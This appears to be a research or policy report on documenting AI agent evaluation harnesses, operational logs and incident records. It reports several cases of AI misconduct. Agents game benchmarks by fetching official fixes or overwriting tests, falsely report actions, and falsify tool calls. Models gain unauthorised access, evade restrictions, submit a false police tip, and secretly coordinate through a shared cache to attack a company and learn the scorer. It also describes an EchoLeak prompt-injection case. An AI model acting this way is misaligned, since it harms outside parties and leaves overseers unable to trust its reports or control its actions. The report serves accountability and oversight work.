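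c_t = C(s_t), a_t ~ π(· | c_t), s_{t+1} = U(s_t, a_t)

until T(s_t) = 1. Here c_t is the text shown to the model at step t, and a_t is the model's response, drawn from its probability distribution π. The weights enter the loop only through π. The rest depends on whoever built the harness and the environment it runs in.

### One test run, step by step

Suppose the electronics shop lets its assistant issue refunds, and the tester wants to know whether it issues the right ones. The test takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the assistant can change a copy of the order database without changing the real one. In one task, a customer wants a refund for opened headphones, which the shop gives only if they are faulty.

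| Step | What happens | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | The harness starts a fresh sandbox and sends the model its instructions, tool definitions and the customer's message | Sandbox image (the stored copy each run starts from); full prompts and tool definitions; model and software versions; sampling settings |
| Tool call | The model outputs a request for the order, and the harness parses and runs it | Format of tool calls; cap on the length of one reply; permissions |
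| Tool output | The lookup returns the order or an error | Tool versions; processor and memory limits; network access; rate limits |
| Context trimming | In a long conversation, the harness shortens or deletes early messages | Size of the context window; when trimming starts; what it removes |
| Retry | After an error, the harness repeats the lookup or shows the error to the model | Which errors trigger a retry, and how many times |
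| Stopping | The model finishes or reaches a limit | Limits on steps, tokens and time; number of attempts at each task |
| Grading | A script checks the database for a refund | Grader version; treatment of crashed runs; how the harness clears the sandbox |

The script checks the database because the assistant's final message may be wrong. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

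Evaluators need the full prompts, not just a summary. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and searched some of the run records for faults. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, told agents to return an empty answer if they could not find the information, but the harness told them to return an answer and set a marker to "false". Some models returned an explanation instead of an empty answer, which lowered their scores. A harness supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included real test tasks as worked examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they then excluded. Anyone with the full prompts could have found both problems.

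Small differences in wording matter too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and renamed or reformatted the tools' inputs and outputs. They scored each kind of change by dividing the new accuracy by the original, capping the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or changed format, but rewording hurt some models much more than others. They used only one harness per benchmark and warn that another could give different results.

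A harness's cap on reply length may affect test results. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on 445 of the problems. When a reply hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at the cap, and 33 of them failed. With a higher cap, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. The cap is therefore probably part of the reason for OpenCode's lower score, although a gain of that size could still be chance (p = 0.076).

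Trimming the conversation made less difference. In mini-SWE-agent, which never trims, 11 of 45 runs of the same model on the hardest problems ended because the conversation outgrew the context window. The two harnesses that trim each lost at most one run this way, but they also failed most of the same problems.

A token budget is easy to misread without the reason for it. METR allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then. The interface METR used had no option for generating several candidate replies at once, so METR's harness used more tokens per action. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

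The number of attempts matters because results vary between runs even when the setup stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low consistency for all the models they tested. They measured consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36.

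With network access, an agent may be able to look up the answer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. After Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the version history of the code, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut off internet access. To work offline, they had to install in advance a program that OpenCode's search tools download on first use.

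The sandbox can also expose answers or make tasks impossible. Zhu, Jin and colleagues audited ten benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, lowering one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points. A record of the sandbox should state which files the agent could write to and whether the websites were live or frozen copies. It should also list tasks that never ran. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems.

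### Processor and memory limits

The hardware limits in a sandbox can change a score even if the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks an agent solves from a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic tried six settings, from strict enforcement of that amount to no limit.

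| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference from baseline |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that went on to fail anyway. Beyond that, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and can succeed with little memory. The memory limit therefore affects which skill the test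 measures.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found effects in the same direction across its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends specifying two values for each task: the resources guaranteed to a run and the level at which the system kills it. If the two are equal, a momentary spike in memory ends the run. Anthropic also advises treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism until the setups are documented and matched. Its staff have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because of API traffic. They have not measured this, but a tester can record the time of each run with very little effort.

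### Experiments that swap the whole harness

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between leading models. They tested three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems, with two runs for each combination. Their minimal harness had no trimming or retries. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the agent's work, detected loops and could return to an earlier state. The average scores, in per cent, were:

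| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In one study, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The researchers had picked models that were nearly tied on a public leaderboard and built harnesses that differed on purpose, so the comparison favours their argument. The changes in ranking are weak evidence because two of the leads in the table are a difference of one attempt in 200. The gain from the minimal to the full harness is more convincing because all three models improved.

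Liu and Han found much smaller effects. For comparison, they repeated runs with nothing changed to see how many results would differ anyway. On the 45 hardest problems, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems. On the other 445, the two were less than 2 points apart. Cost varied more, and with one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

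Part of the disagreement may come from the step limit. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps, which penalises a harness that uses more than it needs. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems. The harnesses also differ. Liu and Han compared finished harnesses that people already use, and even the simplest of these may be better made than one stripped down for an experiment.

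Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks and found the same ranking in all three harness settings. The best score out of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, but the average score for one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, rose by 0.055 in its developer's own harness. A tester who reported only the best attempt would have missed most of this effect. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and harness and found that both the model rankings and the best harness changed with the setting.

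Test results may still depend on the harness as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses in how often they earned at least 80% of the credit for a task (a correlation of −0.73 between model strength and variation). Model strength had almost no correlation with variation in how often they earned full credit (+0.16).

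Evaluators therefore have no fixed correction for converting scores from one harness to another. Comparing harnesses requires repeated runs and enough tasks to detect a difference. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a 5-point difference 80% of the time with 445 tasks.

### When the evaluation harness and the product harness differ

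For a deployed system, the evaluator needs a record of the product harness as well, because a model can fail in one and succeed in the other. The clearest example comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks. In each one, an agent receives the code from a scientific paper and has to reproduce some of its results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used its own harness, CORE-Agent, for every model. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then ran four Claude models in a product harness, Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these scores:

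| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 scored even lower in a general-purpose harness, at 33%, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It solved 19 tasks with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, since the paired test gives a z of at least 2.7 however many tasks both runs solved. After the leaderboard's team corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task, the score in Claude Code rose to 95%. A reader of the original result would have concluded that Opus 4.5 failed most of these tasks, when customers already had a product that could do nearly all of them.

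The team does not know why the gap is so large. The newer models may be tuned to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, but only by four tasks with one run per harness, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model did worse in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, than in METR's own harness. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's harness, but METR estimated it at less than an hour in Codex. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a somewhat different kind of work. METR could not run the two harnesses on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

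The right harness depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator who wants to know what customers will experience should test the product harness or a close copy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises that a test should approximate the conditions of use. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous should use the harness in which it performs best, because someone who steals or downloads the weights need not use the product. A low score in Codex would have been poor evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked an ability. Similarly, if the shop's assistant never issues a wrong refund in a harness without a refund tool, that is little evidence of how the version with one will behave.

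When the scores differ, an evaluator with records of both harnesses can change one setting at a time to look for the cause. Liu and Han did this inside Claude Code with Opus 5. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line or using a year-old release changed the result by at most one task in 45. When they switched off the reasoning that another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes before answering, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two harnesses. An evaluator who tested that setting in only one harness could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the product.

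### Reporting formats

For testing agents, the international network refers evaluators to guidance including METR's example protocol (2024), the work of Rabanser and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues' checklist for judging a benchmark. METR's protocol is a procedure for testing whether a model could do serious harm autonomously. Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card, which a tester would publish with every score. In the table, a dash means that the format's main list has no such item.

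| Subject | METR's protocol | Zhu and colleagues' checklist | Harness Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | – | Versions, availability, rate limits | List, definitions, error format |
| Context | – | – | Window, trimming, retrieval, memory |
| Budgets | Compute worth at least twice the cost of human labour | – | Limits per step and task |
| Errors | A person reads imperfect runs to find the cause | Detect failures of outside services and stop the test | Rules for retries and escalation |
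| Sandbox | – | Frozen, cleared between tasks, isolated from the answers | Type of environment and isolation |
| Repetition | Enough runs for the 95% interval to fall below the danger threshold | Statistical significance | – |
| Permissions | – | – | Limits on side effects; points of human approval |
| Disclosure | Some tasks public, others held back | Public data and harness code | Which records the harness keeps |

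The Harness Card comes closest to what an outside evaluator needs, because it describes the setup behind a particular score. A tester would also need METR's rule on repetition, or something like it, and a record of the memory limits and network access, which none of the three main lists includes by name. Permissions in the product harness deserve particular attention, since an assistant that needs a manager's approval for each refund poses a different risk from one that doesn't.

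Benchmark developers often don't follow even the existing advice. None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met every reporting criterion, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. Liu and Han's study is a good model. It gives the exact version of each harness, names the three settings they deliberately matched (step cap, when trimming starts and network access), and lists the conditions they could not match, with the check they ran on each.

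### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Companies have reasons to resist full disclosure. Prompts and tools are part of what they sell, and Zhang and colleagues note that vendors have strong incentives to make their harnesses different from their rivals'. A description of filters and permissions could also help an attacker bypass them. But neither concern applies to the whole record. A rival gains little from knowing a memory limit or a step cap, whereas the wording of a safety instruction or the threshold of a filter may be worth protecting. Passwords and access keys don't belong in the record, and Liu and Han removed them from the files they released.

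When harness settings are sensitive, a company can give the evaluator the complete documentation in confidence and publish a shorter version. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max roughly followed this approach. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI gave it confidential information relevant to its forecasts. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR had not verified the assurances, so its readers had to trust OpenAI as well as METR. A company could reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the confidential record alongside the results. A later auditor could then confirm that the record had not been altered, though not that it was accurate.

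Withholding the settings from the evaluator as well would do little to stop attackers. System prompts for several chat products already circulate online, so an evaluator without them may know less about the system than attackers do.

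## Operational logs and incident records

Harness documentation describes how someone tested a system, but an evaluator needs records of its use to learn what it did for real users. For example, those records could show that after an order lookup timed out, a shop's AI assistant refunded $180 for opened headphones that worked, without checking the order.

The refund could appear in the run record of that one conversation (companies often call this a transcript), in the operational log of the assistant's continuing use, and in an incident record about the refund itself. These might contain the following:

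| Record | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | The customer's messages, the lookup request, the timeout error, the refund request and the reply, in order | Whether other customers received wrongful refunds |
| Operational log | An entry for this session among 10,000 that day; a new version of the lookup tool at 13:35; repeated timeouts from 13:40 | The full conversation, unless the shop stores run records in the log |
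| Incident record | An accountant noticed the refund on 9 March; staff traced it to the timeout; the assistant now passes such cases to a person | Similar events that nobody noticed |

People write incident records after an incident and choose which evidence to include, so an evaluator who receives only the incident record can't easily test a different explanation. With the run record and the log as well, the evaluator could investigate whether, for example, a new tool version caused timeouts, if the records are complete and accurate.

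### What an investigator needs to know

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence would reveal each one. System factors, such as training data, the system prompt and the harness, are present before the agent starts its task. Contextual factors belong to the occasion, for example an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handles its input, such as overlooking a warning or misreading a request. (The term does not imply a human-like mind.)

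The refund could have a cause of each kind. The system prompt had no instruction for a failed lookup, the lookup timed out, and the assistant treated the error as permission to proceed. The shop could rewrite the prompt, repair the lookup or block refunds without a successful check. To choose well, it needs most of these fields:

| Field | What to record | What it would settle about the refund |
|---|---|---|
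| Time | Start and end of the event, and a time for each action | Whether the lookup failed before the refund |
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, harness and tools, with recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Configuration | System prompt, sampling settings, filters and permissions in force | Whether the assistant could issue refunds without approval |
| Inputs | The user's messages, and any documents or web pages the model received | Whether someone asked it to skip the check |
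| Tool actions | Each call, its result, any error, and the tool's state before and after | Whether money moved |
| Reasoning, where kept | The text the model produced before acting | Whether that text mentioned the timeout |
| Detection | Who or what noticed the event, when and how | How long similar refunds may have continued |
| Response | What people did, when, and whom they told | Whether the remedy worked |
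| Cause | Contributing factors, the evidence for each, and what remains unknown | Which repair would prevent a repeat |

Ezell and colleagues concentrate on causes. An evaluator also needs the detection and response fields to judge how well the company handles incidents.

The paper recommends that every incident report identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include non-sensitive settings and redacted logs. In case an investigator asks, the company should also keep a log of changes to the system and the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, because a filter or parsing code may be at fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have combined to cause the problem. An investigator would have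 needed the list of changes to consider that explanation.

Even a full log may omit facts an investigator needs. If an agent operates a browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Investigators also need to treat reasoning text with caution, because it does not always reflect the process that led to an action. If an assistant's reasoning mentions a timeout error, the error message evidently reached the model, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it did not.

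Public accounts usually lack most of these fields. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories describe what happened but omit the details needed to explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out which happened and assess the fix, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, any reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's defences.

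Public incident databases have the same limitation, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an AI-generated entry about Claude models that gained access to three organisations' systems. It gives misconfigured test environments as the cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analysing the causes of one incident from looking for patterns across many. A short entry like the OECD's is useful for finding patterns, but an outsider could not use it to check the stated cause.

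### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

At 10,000 conversations a day, the shop's assistant handles 10 million sessions in 1,000 days. Suppose that over this period an automatic detector flags suspicious sessions, and staff confirm 30 wrongful refunds among them. To turn this count into a rate, an evaluator needs the number of sessions and the share of incidents that the detector catches. If it catches 60%, the estimate is

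30 / 0.60 = 50 incidents

50 / 10,000,000 = 5 per million sessions

If the shop then installed a detector that caught 90%, it would expect to confirm 45 incidents in the next 10 million sessions, even though the assistant was no worse. Someone comparing the two counts would conclude that wrongful refunds had risen by half. Counts also vary by chance, so even if the 60% is exactly right, a count of 30 is compatible with true rates from about 3.4 to 7.1 incidents per million.

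The 60% itself needs evidence. Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions that the detector did not flag and finds no wrongful refunds. If a share p of all unflagged sessions contained one, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The chance of finding no missed incidents falls to 5% when their rate, p, is about 1 in 1,000 sessions. So even after a clean check, there could be up to about 10,000 missed incidents in 10 million sessions, whereas the shop's estimate assumes only 20. If there were 10,000, the detector would be catching 0.3% of incidents instead of 60%. To lower that upper limit to 20 by random checks alone, the reviewer would have to read about 1.5 million sessions and find no missed incidents.

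The shop has options that take less work. If only 100,000 sessions used the refund tool, the reviewer could draw the 3,000 from those, and finding no wrongful refunds would limit the number missed to about 100. The shop could also compare the detector with a separate source. If its accountants independently found 20 wrongful refunds, and the detector had flagged 12 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. That range implies a total of between 38 and 78 incidents. The comparison assumes that the accountants' cases are typical. If they notice only large refunds, and the detector also catches those more reliably, the true total will be higher.

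The choice of denominator can affect an incident rate even more than the choice of detector. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, for a rate of one in 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower mainly because the wider search included many runs that offered little opportunity for such an incident. The first stage of the wider search looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

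A count reported with its denominator can still mislead readers who apply it to a different setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's session goes wrong.

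### Anthropic's account of unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

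Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a Philadelphia police form to send a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

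| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its account | 83 |

The date of discovery is less certain than the others. It comes from *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on the minor news site Novaknown. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report published in Fortune, gives the date the police learned of the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. When they searched their own records, they found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it. Anthropic's run record could establish what Claude sent, but the police's records were needed to establish what happened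 to the tip afterwards.

The public account covers most of the fields for this incident, including the time, the model, the task, the relevant instructions, the action and the response. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic also notified the agencies involved and began changing its training.

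The cause is less clear. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false tip does not fit this description well, because nothing in the published account suggests that a restriction had blocked the model. A random choice of websites and a gap in the instructions seem at least as important as persistence. Outsiders have less information about the other cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

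The evidence was in the log for 72 days before anyone at Anthropic noticed it. One of the earlier security incidents, from January 2026, took longer to find. Anthropic identified it in August, after its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. The company came across those transcripts while assembling material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity, a result it published on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the false tip. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe, but a search that finds nothing is evidence only about the kind of event it was designed to find.

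If an incident is detected late, the company may already have deleted the log. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for Anthropic to store nothing. The false tip came from Anthropic's own testing, so retention rules for customer data would not have applied. If a customer's agent had sent it under the 30-day default, Anthropic would have deleted the conversation six weeks before anyone looked. Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard retention period that a company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases.

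### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many had tasks they could not complete in the intended way. They found they could leave messages in the cache of Artifactory, the shared service from which they installed software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

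Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The records they received grew considerably between the first visit and the last:

| Visit | Records | What the team could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | At first, about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 reconstructed board entries; later, about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million message entries | No confident conclusions, because it was unsure how complete the records were |
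| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, with answers about how OpenAI had selected them | The agents' reasoning and the main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which it already had, chosen by a simple search for use of the board | Who wrote and read which messages, how the large joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified tool calls |

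OpenAI chose the first transcripts it gave METR by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much these covered, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI's more detailed search found six, and its larger check put the share found at roughly 30%. METR told OpenAI that important events might be missing, and OpenAI then supplied a larger final set of about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw reasoning.

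When METR repeated the test with the larger set, it identified the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share just under 95%. Many transcripts also lacked part of an agent's work, so METR estimates that it could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

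The additional records let METR correct mistakes as well as fill gaps. METR had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. The team also didn't discover the falsified tool calls until that visit. These calls appeared in at least 96 transcripts, although the ones METR found were small and obvious tests.

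About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model called HPIM, which METR could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could therefore read what HPIM had done but could not run it again with, for example, clearer instructions or a task that was possible to complete. METR did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the other 5% or so, and used it to analyse the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI removed the model's cyber filters for this work, raised its usage limits and provided about $400,000 in credits.

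Sol made it possible to complete the investigation in six days but introduced another source of error. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to rely on Sol for much of what they reported.

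The records also had gaps. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so METR estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Some agents had also exchanged messages outside the board. Resets of the agents' software environments had erased records of an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

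OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. METR's investigation therefore largely left out detection and response. It partly covered cause, because one of the questions was whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. But METR could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations, which could take weeks or months, to cover whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would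 work.

With its final set of records, METR could reconstruct most of what the agents did in that week, but it could not explain why HPIM behaved as it did or judge whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report says so, and one of the marked omissions concerns how OpenAI trained and used HPIM. METR's later agreement to investigate the security incidents at Anthropic includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

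### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess credit. The shop's AI assistant would probably not qualify as high-risk. The Act defines a provider as an organization or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses the system professionally.

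| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and must tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, within 10 days for a death, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

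Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed on in May 2026, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so it appears to have little practical effect until those rules apply.

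Since August 2025, a separate provision, Article 55, has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which asked companies to report "the chain of events" leading to an incident and to analyse its root cause.

In the United States, the main duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.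 The report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not specify which operational logs to keep or for how long.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If an audit covers logging, the auditor might find weaknesses in it before an incident occurs.

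### Whether these duties would have been enough

The false police tip would probably not have triggered a report under any of these rules. It injured nobody, and the police never acted on it, so it falls well short of California's definition and almost certainly of the EU's. If a similar event qualified, the deadline would start when the company discovered it. Anthropic told the police nine days after the reported discovery, which is within 15 days but well beyond 72 hours. Neither limit would have shortened the 72 days before discovery.

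The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs, had it applied, would have been long enough to preserve the tip. But a company that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed would have lost the record of the January security incident, which Anthropic found in August.

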